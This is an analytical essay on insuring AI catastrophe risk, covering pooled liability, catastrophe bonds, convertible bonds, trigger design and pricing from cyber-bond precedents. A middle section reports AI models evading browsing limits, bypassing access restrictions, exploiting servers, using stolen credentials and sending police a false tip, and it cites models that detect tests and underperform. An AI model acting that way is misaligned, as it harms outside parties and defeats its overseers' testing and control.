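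Someone has to make AI developers take care. A mutual insurer could charge a careless member more or refuse to insure it, and if the law required insurance, a refusal would force the company to close. Safety research has a similar free-rider problem, since other developers can often copy a result without paying for it. A mutual could fund the research from members' contributions. This should be easier with five companies than with 95, because each contribution makes a more visible difference in a small group.

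Shared liability could also unite developers against victims. If rivals had to pay the remainder of a $900 billion judgment, they would want the responsible developer to win in court, and employees who knew about its mistakes might face hostility from the whole industry. Strict liability would reduce this problem because there would be less to dispute. Friedman's proposal needs clear liability law anyway, since rivals would owe nothing if courts never held the first developer responsible.

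These arrangements could hurt new companies most. A startup in the pool would become partly responsible for the accidents of companies hundreds of times its size, and established developers that set the mutual's standards might choose ones that a newcomer could not afford. In 2024, Trout played down the general concern about barriers to entry, arguing that AI development tends toward a few large companies anyway. But xAI, now SpaceXAI, was founded only in 2023, so the list of frontier developers is not yet fixed.

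Small companies could contribute less or nothing. The nuclear system exempts reactors below 100 megawatts from retrospective premiums and requires them to carry no more than $74 million of insurance. The federal government would pay for damage above the required insurance, up to a total of $560 million. The exemption makes some sense because a small reactor contains less radioactive material. But a small AI company might be as able as a large one to release a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. If it were exempt, neither its investors nor its rivals' investors would pay for most of the harm.

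## What event makes investors lose their money

Insurers and industry pools normally pay when a company owes someone damages. Bonds can use almost any event as a trigger, as long as the contract defines it clearly enough for both sides to tell whether it has happened.

*Catalysing Cyber Risk Transfer to Capital Markets* (Pain 2024) describes four triggers in existing catastrophe bonds: the sponsor's own losses, a computer model's estimate of those losses, the losses of the whole insurance industry, and a measured quantity such as the strength of an earthquake (a "parametric" trigger). Nobody has a reliable computer model of the damage from an AI disaster, so a trigger based on modelled losses is not yet practical for AI. An AI instrument could also use a court judgment, a test result or a safety score.

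Every trigger involves some basis risk, the risk that the payout does not match the loss. A bond might pay nothing after a disaster, or pay in full when hardly anyone was harmed.

| Trigger | Speed | Basis risk | Who settles attribution | How the developer could influence it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court judgment | Years | Low, if victims can prove their case | A judge | Delaying, appealing or settling |
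| Developer's own losses | Months to years | Low for the developer, higher for victims | Whoever reviews its claims | Choosing which claims to contest |
| Industry-wide losses | Months | High if insurers exclude AI | Nobody has to decide whose model it was | Very little |
| Measured event | Days to months | High | Depends on the event | Controlling the data, or causing the event |
| Test result or safety score | Days to months | Very high, because no loss has occurred yet | The tester knows which model it tested | Choosing, preparing for or avoiding tests |

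The developer's incentives also depend on the instrument. After an accident, a developer covered by a catastrophe bond would want it to pay out, because the money covers claims it would otherwise owe. A developer whose CoCo would dilute its shareholders would want to avoid the trigger. A developer that controls the evidence could therefore be tempted to exaggerate an incident in the first case and to hide it in the second.

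### Triggers that wait for harm

Reti and Weil consider court-awarded damages an accurate but slow trigger. A lawsuit over an accident in the last year of a three-year bond could easily continue for another five years, and bond buyers would have to leave their money in the vehicle until the lawsuit ended. According to Pain, investors in cyber bonds already prefer to cover rare, extreme events, partly because smaller claims can tie up collateral after the contract ends.

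Settlements would complicate a court trigger. If they counted toward the trigger, a developer could settle generously with the bond buyers' money. If only judgments counted, the developer would have a reason to fight cases it would otherwise settle, and victims would wait longer.

Reti and Weil suggest combining two triggers. A measured technical failure would move the investors' money into escrow, and a court would then have to confirm liability before anyone received it. This would keep the bond from expiring during the lawsuit, but victims would wait just as long as if a court ruling were the only trigger.

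Most cyber bonds pay out based on the sponsor's own losses. Judging by Pain's list of deals, they accounted for about $735 million of the roughly $800 million outstanding in late 2024. Insurers have good reason to prefer these bonds because a mismatch between payout and loss can affect their credit ratings and the capital they must hold. For an AI developer, the equivalent losses would be damages, settlements and repair costs. The contract would have to count what the developer owes as well as what it has paid, because a bankrupt company stops paying claims.

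Even this trigger can surprise investors. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The insured losses were probably too small to trigger any cyber bond, but some investors had reportedly not realized that accidents could count as well as attacks. The contract for an AI bond would have to settle harder questions, such as whether it covered losses caused by a criminal using a model, a model that tricked an innocent person into helping it, or an accident involving two developers' models.

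A trigger based on industry-wide losses avoids the argument over whose model was responsible. Swiss Re's $50 million Matterhorn Re bond pays out if a single cyber event costs the insurance industry more than a set amount. But industry-loss indexes count only insured losses, and insurers are now excluding AI damage from many policies, so an AI disaster could do enormous damage and barely raise the index.

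Reti and Weil also warn that sharing the cost across developers could give each one less reason to be careful. Some existing contracts deal with a similar mismatch by paying out only if the buyer of protection has also lost a specified amount. An AI version could require the developer's own model to have caused a minimum share of the damage, but that would bring back the argument over attribution.

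Hannover Re's Cumulus Re has the clearest measured trigger in the cyber market. For the original bond, issued in April 2024 for $13.75 million, the trigger was the length of an outage in a major cloud provider's US regions. Outsiders can time an outage, and Hannover Re cannot easily cause one. But an AI developer that sponsored a bond against outages of its own service could trigger it by switching the service off.

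### What happened to the pandemic bonds

The World Bank's pandemic bonds show how slow a trigger based on measurements can be when investors want protection against false alarms. The bank sold $320 million of the bonds in 2017 to raise emergency money for poor countries. The trigger depended on the number of deaths, the growth of the outbreak and its spread between countries, and it could not be met until 12 weeks after the outbreak began.

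An Ebola outbreak that started in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,200 people, but the bonds paid nothing because they required at least 20 deaths in a second country. The World Health Organization declared COVID-19 a pandemic on March 11, 2020, but the bonds and some related contracts did not pay out until mid-April, when they released about $196 million for 64 countries, or about $3 million each. Critics complained that money meant to help contain an outbreak arrived after the virus had spread around the world.

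The strict conditions made investors less likely to lose money over a small outbreak, which kept the bonds cheaper. A developer could face the same trade-off if its bond paid only after, say, 100 confirmed deaths from an AI-assisted attack. Investigators might need months to establish that the attacker had used a model at all.

### Should developers write their own triggers?

Hurricane severity can be measured by wind speed, but there is no agreed scale for the severity of a flawed AI model. Leung and colleagues attribute the absence of AI catastrophe bonds to the lack of an accepted parametric trigger. They considered using outages, the withdrawal of a faulty model version and reports published after an incident as triggers, but concluded that these might not closely track insured losses. They expect such bonds to appear only after the market has gathered enough incident data to define a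 trigger.

They were discussing a different bond from the one Reti and Weil propose. It would protect insurers whose customers all rely on the same model. These insurers and their customers have little influence over how the developer behaves, so moral hazard would be low. A bond sponsored by the developer would have the same basis risk and more moral hazard.

Papyshev and colleagues would let developers write their own definitions of the trigger and leave auditors and investors to judge them. They think the market doesn't need an agreed definition. They argue that no outsider can list every way an AI system might misbehave, and that any official list would soon be out of date.

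That might well get bonds sold, but bond buyers care about how often they lose money, while victims care about whether the payout follows the harm. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a disaster each year, and compare two triggers:

| | Trigger A | Trigger B |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a payout after a disaster | 2% | 1% |
| Yearly chance of a payout without a disaster | 0% | 1% |
| Total chance of a payout | 2% | 2% |
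| Coupon under Reti and Weil's formula | 10–14% | 10–14% |
| Disasters after which victims get nothing | None | Half |

The two bonds would cost the developer about the same, and buyers would have little reason to prefer the first. An auditor's poor rating for Trigger B would raise the coupon only if it convinced buyers they would lose money more often. So self-written triggers could get buyers and sellers to agree without reducing the basis risk that worries Leung and colleagues.

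Someone would have to examine the triggers on behalf of victims. For instance, a regulator could write 20 detailed disaster scenarios and reject any trigger that would pay out in fewer than 15 of them. Developers could still write triggers for new kinds of failure, but they could not save money by covering only the least likely failures.

### Triggers that respond to rising risk

All the triggers discussed so far require harm, or at least a major disruption. Investors could instead lose money after a failed safety test, a lower safety score or a near miss. Reti and Weil give the example of a model that gains access to more than a certain amount of resources without permission. Such an event might do no damage, but it would be a serious warning.

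A warning trigger suits a CoCo better than a catastrophe bond, because there may not yet be anyone to compensate. The disadvantage of a warning trigger is that the developer produces much of the evidence and can choose to produce less.

Suppose a developer is considering an optional $50 million test with a 10% chance of revealing a serious flaw. Fixing the flaw would cost $1 billion. Releasing the model with the flaw would cost shareholders an expected $3 billion. The test is therefore worth

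10% × ($3 billion − $1 billion) − $0.05 billion = $0.15 billion

Now suppose that a failed test converts the developer's CoCo, which costs shareholders another $3.3 billion, as conversion at $0.50 did in the earlier example. The value of the test becomes

10% × ($3 billion − $1 billion − $3.3 billion) − $0.05 billion = −$0.18 billion

Under this trigger, a developer that served only its shareholders would skip the test and release the model without knowing about the flaw, which would make an accident more likely.

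One solution is to have outsiders run a fixed set of tests before every release and to treat a missed test as a failure. Another is to convert the bond only if the developer releases a model without fixing a known flaw. The optional test would then be worth $0.15 billion again, because the developer could fix the flaw and avoid conversion. This would remove the penalty for testing, but an outsider would still have to check that the fix worked.

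Outside tests have weaknesses too. A developer that knows the questions in advance can train its model to pass them. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) also cites studies which found that frontier models can recognize some tests and perform below their real ability. Investors might then keep their money because of a good result that was very weak evidence of safety.

A safety score that combines many tests and inspections would depend less on any one result. The Catastrophic Risk Index that Reti and Weil want to use for their coupon could serve as a trigger, but with a sharp threshold, a small change in the score would move a large sum. If a $10 billion bond lost all its principal when the score fell below 70, a developer that scored 71 would have a strong incentive to argue about two points. If the bond instead lost 2% of its principal for each point below 70, a fall from 71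 to 69 would cost bondholders $200 million, which would reduce the pressure on the assessors but not remove it.

### Measures borrowed from bank capital rules

Bank CoCos usually have triggers based on capital ratios, and Mehta has designed three measures that would serve as triggers for AI. The measures apply to the models that developers use internally, which are often more capable than the ones they sell.

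The first, Effective Compute-at-Risk, estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the effective amount of computing used to train the model. A is its autonomy and R is its reach, meaning how many systems and users it could affect. Both A and R range from 0 to 1, where 1 is the level of the industry's most autonomous model for A and its most widely used model for R.

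The second measure, Cumulative Red-Team Hours, counts the time that experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave. It gives more weight to independent testers and to those with better access:

CRTH = sum of (hours × independence × access)

Mehta's provisional weights for access run from 0.2 for testers who can only send the model questions to 1.0 for those who can examine its internal workings. If fully independent experts spend 2,000 hours testing the model, their work counts as 400 weighted hours if they can only send it questions and 2,000 if they have full access.

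The third measure, the Alignment Robustness Score, runs from 0 to 1. It reflects how consistently the model behaves safely when testers try to trick it or give it long tasks.

Under Mehta's proposal, a high ECAR, few weighted hours or a low robustness score would oblige a developer to isolate the model, restrict its tools, release it more slowly or pay for more audits. Investors would lose money only indirectly. A CoCo could use the same measures as triggers. Using weighted hours would avoid the problem in the last example, because testing less would bring a developer closer to conversion. But this trigger would reward effort rather than discoveries, so a developer might buy thousands of hours of easy testing. Mehta suggests giving less weight to hours spent on weaknesses that others have already tested thoroughly.

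With the first measure, a rival's release could lower a developer's ECAR, so a bond would need a fixed scale. Suppose a model has C = 100, A = 0.8 and R = 0.5, which gives an ECAR of 40. If a rival then releases a model twice as autonomous as the previous leader, A falls to 0.4 and ECAR to 20. The first developer's bonds would be less likely to convert, even though its model was as dangerous as before.

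Mehta expects developers to manipulate the measures, as banks did by choosing favorable assumptions when they calculated their own risks. Bank regulators now require a bank's own figure for its risk-weighted assets to be at least 72.5% of the figure under a standard method. Mehta would similarly require outside audits and standard tables for autonomy and reach, and would make developers publish both their own figure and the standard one.

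These are sensible protections, but Mehta acknowledges that "AI capital" is harder to verify than a bank's capital and that the measures could provide false assurance. Rough estimates may be good enough to decide how often to audit a model, but they are a weaker basis for canceling $10 billion of debt because investors who lost money would have a strong incentive to challenge them in court.

### Anthropic's October 2026 disclosure as a test case

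Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes unintended actions that its Claude models took on real websites during testing and internal use. It reports that the models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on their browsing tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

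In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a false homicide tip and left the name and contact fields empty, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Philadelphia police received the tip on July 18, according to Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). They learned its source from Anthropic on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

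The table shows how each trigger would probably have handled these events, assuming that Anthropic had a suitable bond in place.

| Trigger | Result | Earliest date | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court judgment | No payout, because there was little harm to sue over | None | Anthropic's records, presented in court |
| Developer's own losses | No payout, unless the bond covered small costs such as the investigation | After October 9 | Anthropic's accounts |
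| Industry-wide losses | No payout | None | Insurers' claims |
| Measured harm, such as $1 billion of damage | No payout | None | Public records and damage estimates |
| Measured warning, such as any unauthorized action on an outside system | Payout | October 7, 81 days after the false tip | Anthropic's records |
| Failed test or lower safety score | Possible, if assessors counted behavior outside their own tests | October 9 | Anthropic's report |

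The triggers that require harm produce a reasonable result, since hardly anyone needed compensation. The measured-warning trigger would have been set off by a real problem, but it would also have treated a false tip the same as an attack on a power station. A usable version would need levels of severity, assigned by someone other than Anthropic. Anthropic did not name the affected organizations, partly at their request, so bondholders could not have checked its judgment.

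More serious incidents earlier in the year would have come closer to meeting a sensible warning trigger. During one cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that reached 15 real systems, according to Fortune (2026). The model obtained and used a security company's credentials.

Anthropic found three such incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of its models' work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some transcripts. A fourth incident, from January, came to light in August because staff were collecting transcripts to share with the outside evaluator METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged. Anthropic found nothing else as severe.

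If each new discovery could have converted a bond, Anthropic would have had a financial reason to stop after the first search. In all four cases, its models were also connected to the internet by accident. Mehta's formula would have given a model that was supposedly cut off from the internet a reach close to zero, and therefore a very low ECAR, while it was breaking into other companies' systems.

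Investors would not always have to rely on the developer to learn of an incident. Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) reports that the AI company Hugging Face itself detected the break-in by OpenAI's models. The Philadelphia police had the false tip from the start, but nothing on the form identified Anthropic.

The UK AI Security Institute, a public body, reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 test runs. A bond would need this kind of independent evidence, but the institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the safeguards on Anthropic's publicly released models were switched off, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Shareholders facing conversion would argue that the test conditions had caused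 the incident, while bondholders who stood to gain would blame the model. The contract would have to specify in advance which test conditions count.

The bond's terms would also have to allow for late discoveries. If a one-year bond covering the January incident had matured in June, investors would have gotten their money back two months before Anthropic knew about it. The vehicle could keep part of the principal for another year, but investors would want extra interest for the wait.

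## Pricing a loss that has never happened

Once a contract defines the event that would cost investors their money, the investors have to decide how much to charge for the risk. Buyers of hurricane bonds can start from more than a century of storm records. No AI system has caused a catastrophe, so buyers of an AI bond would have to base the price on judgment, and they would charge extra because they could not check that judgment against past losses.

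### What investors charge for

The coupon must first cover the expected loss, so investors need at least 2% a year to break even on a bond with an expected annual loss of 2%.

Investors also charge for uncertainty about the 2% estimate. This uncertainty matters little to someone who buys a single bond, because an even chance that the true figure is 0.2% or 3.8% gives the same average loss as a known 2%. It matters more to a fund that holds 20 similar bonds. If each has a 2% chance of failing, the fund has about a 0.7% chance of losing three or more in a year. If there is an even chance that all 20 have a 0.2% risk or all 20 have a 3.8% risk, the figure rises to about 1.9%, because an estimate that is too low for one bond is too low for all of them. Many investors also dislike unknown odds more than this arithmetic justifies, which economists call ambiguity aversion.

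A further charge covers losses that arrive at a bad time. A fund misses a dollar more during a crash, when its other investments have fallen and its clients want their money back. Let p be the expected loss, q the chance that a crash accompanies the disaster, and v the value of a dollar in a crash compared with a dollar in normal times. The fund then needs at least

p × (1 + q × (v − 1))

Hurricanes rarely cause market crashes, so a fund needs about 2% in compensation for a 2% expected hurricane loss. If an AI disaster always came with a crash, and the fund valued money twice as highly in a crash, it would need 4% for the same expected loss, before any charge for uncertainty.

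Nobody can measure q for AI, and the evidence from cyberattacks is ambiguous. Pain cites an analysis which found that large cyber incidents, like hurricanes, had little lasting effect on American share prices, but none of those incidents was a catastrophe. Pain also cites a simulation of two cyber bonds from different sponsors. In close to 40% of the cases where one bond lost everything, holders of the other lost nothing. Both bonds lost money in the remaining 60% or so, which would be unusual for a Florida hurricane bond and a Japanese earthquake bond, though Pain presents the result as encouraging.

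Finally, investors want to be paid for holding something they may struggle to sell. Perhaps 10 to 15 investors took part in the first cyber bonds, compared with as many as 30 to 40 for a single natural-disaster bond. A fund that needed cash quickly might have to accept a poor price from one of the few other investors who understood the risk.

### How beliefs about risk change the coupon

Reti and Weil's formula combines all these charges into one number between 4 and 6, which they multiply by the expected loss and add to it. With 5, the middle of their range:

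coupon = expected loss × (1 + 5)

| Expected loss, per year | Coupon | Yearly cost of $100 million of cover |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.2% | $1.2 million |
| 2% | 12% | $12 million |
| 10% | 60% | $60 million |

The formula magnifies disagreements about expected loss. If one person estimates the expected loss at 10% and another at 2%, their estimates differ by 8 percentage points, but the coupons they calculate differ by 48 percentage points.

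At the high end, the developer would not buy the protection. In the earlier example, where the developer's investors wanted a 20% return, self-insurance cost 16% a year plus the expected loss. The bond, at six times the expected loss, costs the same when the expected loss is 3.2%, since 6 × 3.2% = 16% + 3.2%. Above that, it would cost the developer less to set aside its own money.

Published estimates for disasters that insurance might partly cover fall between the first two rows. Trout's conversations with insurers suggested annual premiums of 6–10% of the limit for a few hundred million dollars of cover. Under the formula, those premiums imply an expected loss of 1–1.7%.

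In *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) asked biology and biosecurity experts how likely people are to cause, deliberately or accidentally, an epidemic that kills more than 100,000. The median estimate was 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI models could match a team of top virologists at troubleshooting laboratory work. A bond that lost everything in such an epidemic would need a coupon of 1.8% at the lower risk and 9% at the higher. Part of that risk has nothing to do with AI, so a bond covering only AI-enabled epidemics would need a smaller coupon.

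Estimates of the risk of human extinction are often higher, but they don't belong in this formula. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, published in the *International Journal of Forecasting* in 2025, AI specialists gave a median 3% chance that AI would wipe out humanity by 2100. Forecasters with strong track records gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and about 2%. Even 12%, spread evenly over 78 years, is about 0.16% a year. Someone with a grim view of the century could therefore accept a low coupon on a three-year bond, unless they expected the danger to peak during those three years. The risk of extinction also adds nothing to the price that investors would rationally demand, because none of them would survive to bear the loss.

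### Cyber bonds as a test

Cyber catastrophe bonds are the closest available test of whether investors can learn to price a new technological risk. Like AI disasters, large cyberattacks change with technology, involve intelligent adversaries and could hit thousands of companies at once.

The insurer Beazley sold what it calls the first cyber catastrophe bond in January 2023, according to Araullo's *Beazley adds $300m cyber cat bond as ILS strategy deepens*. It placed $81.5 million that year in three private deals with small groups of investors, then moved to standard bonds, which large investors can resell. Beazley's first standard bond would start to pay out if a single cyber event cost the company more than $500 million. Its modelers put the chance of that at 1.71% a year and the expected loss to investors at 1.26%, and Artemis reported that sellers initially offered a coupon of 12–13%.

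| Bonds | Expected loss | Coupon | Risk multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| First four standard cyber bonds, late 2023 | | 9.25–13% | Over 8 on average |
| Beazley's three 2024 bonds | 1.15% | 12.25% | 10.7 |
| Beazley's three-part bond, late 2025 | 1.39% | 8.83% | 6.8 |
| Chubb's bond, late 2025 | | | 5.4 |
| All catastrophe bonds, late 2025 | | | 2.4 |

Investors at first charged about twice as much for cyber risk as for other hard-to-model risks. Pain gives an average multiple of around 4 for those other risks, such as volcanic eruptions and meteorite impacts. Beazley and the other sponsors may have accepted the high price because they wanted to open up a source of capital they could use again.

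The multiples then fell quickly. According to Artemis' *Cyber cat bond "innovation premium" largely eroded*, Beazley's average multiple was 36% lower on its late-2025 bond than on its 2024 bonds. Artemis' *Novelty premium in cyber cat bonds has reduced* cites figures from the rating agency AM Best, which gives a range of 10.5 to 11.3 for Beazley's 2024 issues and 5.1 to 8.5 for the three parts of the newer bond. Chubb's multiple fell from 6.7 to 5.4, even though its newer bond adds up losses over a year, which should make a payout more likely. The standard cyber bond market grew from $785 million at the end of 2024 to $1.235 billion at the end of 2025.

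Gallagher Securities, which earns money by arranging such bonds, announced that investors no longer charged extra for novelty. AM Best was less sure, and the table supports its doubts, because the multiple investors charged for cyber risk was still more than twice the market average.

The December 2025 Beazley bond also shows that a single multiple is a poor guide to the rarest risks. Its three parts paid 7%, 9% and 10.5%, according to The Royal Gazette. The riskiest part had an expected loss of 2.05%, a multiple of about 5. The safest had an expected loss of 0.82%, a multiple of about 8.5. A straight line through those two points gives

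coupon = 4.7% + 2.8 × expected loss

For an expected loss of 0.2%, this line gives about 5.3%, more than four times the 1.2% in the earlier table. For 10%, it gives about 33% instead of 60%. Two points are weak evidence for the line, and nobody has sold a cyber bond with an expected loss near 0.2% or 10%. But investors must tie up their money even when the risk is small, so they probably want a minimum return. Cover for a very unlikely AI catastrophe would then cost much more than Reti and Weil's formula suggests.

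### What investors learned from three quiet years

None of the cyber bonds appears to have paid out so far, so the fall in investors' price did not come from seeing how large the losses were. Three years without a payout are weak evidence that the risk is low. If the yearly chance of a payout is 1.71%, as the modelers of Beazley's first standard bond estimated, the probability of three years without one is 95%. If the yearly chance were five times as high, that probability would still be 76%. An investor who began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely should still give the higher one a probability of about 45%.

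AM Best suggests that investors may have become more comfortable because sponsors disclosed more about their customers, models and prices. Beazley gave outside modelers its detailed underwriting data and let investors see the results of two competing models, which is rare for bonds that cover property. An AI developer could similarly give two independent firms access to its AI models and incident records.

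Money was also plentiful. Catastrophe bonds returned 14.1% in the year to June 2025, according to Araullo, and investors were keen to buy more. Beazley had planned to raise at least $200 million in December and raised $300 million.

In 2018, two American utilities sponsored the first bonds to cover only wildfire. Pain notes that investors charged hardly anything extra for novelty, perhaps because they thought they understood what makes fires spread. Within months, California's Camp Fire wiped out one of the two bonds, the $200 million Cal Phoenix Re. A single loss doesn't prove that the price was wrong, but it shows that a small novelty charge isn't evidence that a price is accurate.

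AI then changed the cyber risk. In April 2026, Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview, a model able to discover and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. Investors had priced all the standard cyber bonds then outstanding without it in mind, and Beazley's newest bond runs until the end of 2028. Artemis warned in *AI treated as force-multiplier for cyber losses. Introduces aggregation, correlation risks* that AI could add risks to existing bonds that the bonds' models had not included.

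According to Artemis (2026), the investment manager Man Group argued in July that existing cyber bonds should be fairly well protected, because most pay out only if a single event causes very large losses. Under such terms, a hundred AI-assisted attacks that each cost an insurer $20 million would cost it $2 billion in total without triggering a bond that started at $500 million per event. This protection does not apply to Chubb's newer bond, which adds together losses from separate events.

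Cyber insurance became cheaper in early 2026. According to S&P Global, Mythos made insurers wary, but they had not yet seen the mass claims they feared. No new standard cyber bond had appeared in 2026 by early September. Artemis' *Beazley returns with $200m target for fifth PoleStar Re cyber catastrophe bond* (2026) reports that Beazley returned to the market on November 23, seeking at least $200 million. The bond's coupon will be the first good evidence of whether bond investors charge more after Mythos, although cheap reinsurance could hide part of any increase.

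One encouraging sign for AI bonds is that investors in the cyber market agreed on a price for a poorly understood risk, and within two years were willing to bear it for much less. This doesn't show that either price was right. Cyber is also an easier case, because Beazley's losses depend on thousands of customers whose security it can inspect and whose behavior it doesn't control, while an AI developer's bond would depend heavily on the decisions of the company that sold it.

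### Pricing without a loss record

Insurers have priced risks without a loss record before. When American insurers formed pools to cover nuclear plants in 1957, commercial reactors had almost no operating history. The pools offered up to $60 million of coverage per plant and based each premium on features such as the plant's type, size and location. They also treated the price as provisional, putting most of each premium into a reserve and returning much of that money to owners about ten years later if losses stayed low.

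A refund of this kind would suit AI because a developer could pay a high coupon while investors were unsure of the danger and recover part of it if the danger proved smaller than feared. But several years without a loss would be weak evidence of how likely such a rare event is, and the pool would have refunded money it might need later.

The nuclear insurers' record is hard to judge for the same reason. Owners now pay about $1.5 million a year per site for $500 million of cover, or 0.3%. Across more than 50 sites, that comes to around $80 million a year, more than the $71 million insurers eventually paid for Three Mile Island, before adjusting for inflation. Insurers may have overcharged, or they may be charging correctly for a worse accident that has not happened. They also never had to price the worst accident, because their liability stopped at a fixed limit. The precedent therefore supports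 selling AI cover up to a cap, but it is little help in pricing losses above that cap.

Modern insurers can also use scenarios. *Cyber insurance unpacked* (Currat, Perry and Yong, 2026) explains that modeling firms describe possible attacks, estimate how likely and how costly each would be, and simulate many years of them. The expected loss is the average share of the principal that investors lose in a simulated year. Modelers can also take a real incident and estimate what it would have cost if, for example, the disruption had lasted longer. Anthropic's and OpenAI's recent incidents would be natural starting points.

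The difficulty is that small doubts multiply. Suppose modelers think that there is a 4% chance each year of a serious AI-run attack on a power grid, a 20% chance that such an attack causes enough damage to trigger the bond, and that investors would then lose half their money on average. The expected loss is

4% × 20% × 50% = 0.4%

| | Chance of attack | Chance it triggers the bond | Share of principal lost | Expected loss | Coupon |
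|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every estimate halved | 2% | 10% | 25% | 0.05% | 0.3% |
| Central estimate | 4% | 20% | 50% | 0.4% | 2.4% |
| Every estimate doubled | 8% | 40% | 100% | 3.2% | 19.2% |

The highest coupon is 64 times the lowest, even though no estimate was off by more than a factor of two. The three estimates are unlikely to all be that far off in the same direction, but modelers who are too optimistic about AI might well get all three wrong in this way.

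Trout and colleagues want insurers to use safety test results in place of loss data, much as cyber insurers use simulated break-ins. This would at least give modelers recent measurements of the system whose risk they are pricing. A test can show how often a model obeys malicious requests, but someone still has to estimate how often criminals would make such requests and how much damage they would do.

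### Why the estimates go out of date

Even good data on past AI losses might mislead investors. Trout and colleagues describe a rough index in which AI incidents doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while AI use grew by about 350% a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80%. Over roughly the same years, the worst cases became more serious, going from an invented airline refund policy to lawsuits over deaths. An insurer that extrapolated from the falling rate of ordinary incidents would charge less each year, even if the rare disaster that a catastrophe bond covers was becoming more likely. Trout and colleagues consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions.

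They also report that the length of tasks AI agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months. At that rate, it would double nine times over the life of a three-year bond, so at maturity agents could be completing tasks about 500 times as long as when investors set the price. The danger would not necessarily grow as fast, but a fixed estimate of it would be hard to defend.

Catastrophe models take longer to update. CyberCube plans to release the next full version of its cyber model in mid-2027, more than a year after Mythos. A bond could deal with this by lasting only six months, or by letting the coupon change after each major model release. Both would protect investors, but sponsors would lose the price certainty they usually want.

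Currat and colleagues find no agreement even on whether cyber insurance is overpriced or underpriced. Some people think insurers charge too much because they are cautious about the unknown, while others think they charge too little because no truly systemic attack has ever happened.

A developer will usually know more about its own models than the buyers do, which can lead to what insurers call adverse selection. Suppose one developer has an expected loss of 0.5% a year and another 3.5%. If buyers can't tell them apart, they might charge both 12%, six times the average expected loss of 2%. That is 24 times the safer developer's expected loss but only about 3.4 times the riskier one's, so the safer developer has much more reason not to sell. If it doesn't, buyers should realize that the remaining seller is the risky one and charge 21%, six times its expected loss.

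Outside inspection would reduce the problem. Trout and colleagues mention an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted text from different companies' comparable models and got dramatically different results. Such results would give buyers a reason to charge the companies different prices. Compulsory cover would stop the safer developer from leaving, but that developer would then subsidize the riskier one until buyers could tell them apart.

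### What an unsold bond would mean

Whether a failed sale would be a warning about the risk, as Reti and Weil argue, depends on why investors refused to buy. Suppose a developer offers a 12% coupon and two groups of investors refuse because they want 13%:

| | Cautious investors | Worried investors |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 2% | 9% |
| Charge for an uncertain estimate | 4% | 2% |
| Charge for losing money in a crash | 4% | 1% |
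| Charge for a bond that is hard to resell | 3% | 1% |
| Required coupon | 13% | 13% |

The worried investors think the bond is more than four times as dangerous as the cautious ones do, but a regulator would see the same failed sale in both cases. Some funds might not even get as far as estimating the risk. Pain notes that a fund may need permission from the trustees of pension funds or sovereign wealth funds before it can buy an unfamiliar kind of bond, and that getting it can take a long time.

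CyberCube's Baker told Artemis that the cyber market in 2026 was short of sponsors rather than investors, so the lack of sales was not a warning about cyber risk.

Prices from successful sales can also be misleading. Estimating the risk of Beazley's bonds by dividing their coupons by 6 would have given about 2.0% for the 2024 bonds and 1.5% for the late-2025 one, a drop of 28%. The modeled expected loss rose by 21% over the same period. Most of the price change reflected the return investors wanted for bearing the risk, not how large they thought the risk was.

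Comparing two bonds' coupons would be more useful, because the difference is easier to interpret than the level of either one. If two developers sold bonds with identical terms on the same day, investors would charge both roughly the same for novelty, resale and market crashes. Suppose one developer had to pay 15% and the other 9%. Based on the slope of the line through Beazley's prices, the 6-point gap would suggest that investors put the expected loss about 2 percentage points higher for the first developer. A regulator would learn which company investors considered more dangerous.

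The seller could also publish all bids, including those it rejected. A failed sale is much less alarming if many investors bid 13% for a bond offered at 12% than if nobody would buy at 40%.

### How much money investors could supply

The whole catastrophe bond market would be too small to cover losses in the largest AI scenarios. Investors held $56 billion of these bonds in mid-2025. Outside investors had put about $121 billion into reinsurance in total, including those bonds, and most of it was already committed to natural disasters.

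One of the people Pain interviewed for the 2024 study thought that specialist funds might in principle put 5–10% of their money into cyber, or about $5 billion to $10 billion, but that new bonds worth $2 billion to $3 billion over the next three years were more achievable. A similar share for AI would be useful for a serious accident and almost irrelevant to a catastrophe:

| Source of money | Amount | Share of a $5 trillion loss |
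|---|---|---|
| Standard cyber bonds, end of 2025 | $1.235 billion | 0.02% |
| Upper estimate of possible cyber capacity | $10 billion | 0.2% |
| All catastrophe bonds, mid-2025 | $56 billion | 1.1% |
| All outside capital in reinsurance, mid-2025 | $121 billion | 2.4% |

Trout and colleagues expect private markets to provide limited cover for AI catastrophes below $50 billion and virtually none above that. For comparison, they put American losses at roughly $150 billion for the September 11 attacks and $20 trillion for COVID-19, both in 2026 dollars. They warn that an AI disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it slowed the economy. No bond is likely to cover most of that lost output.

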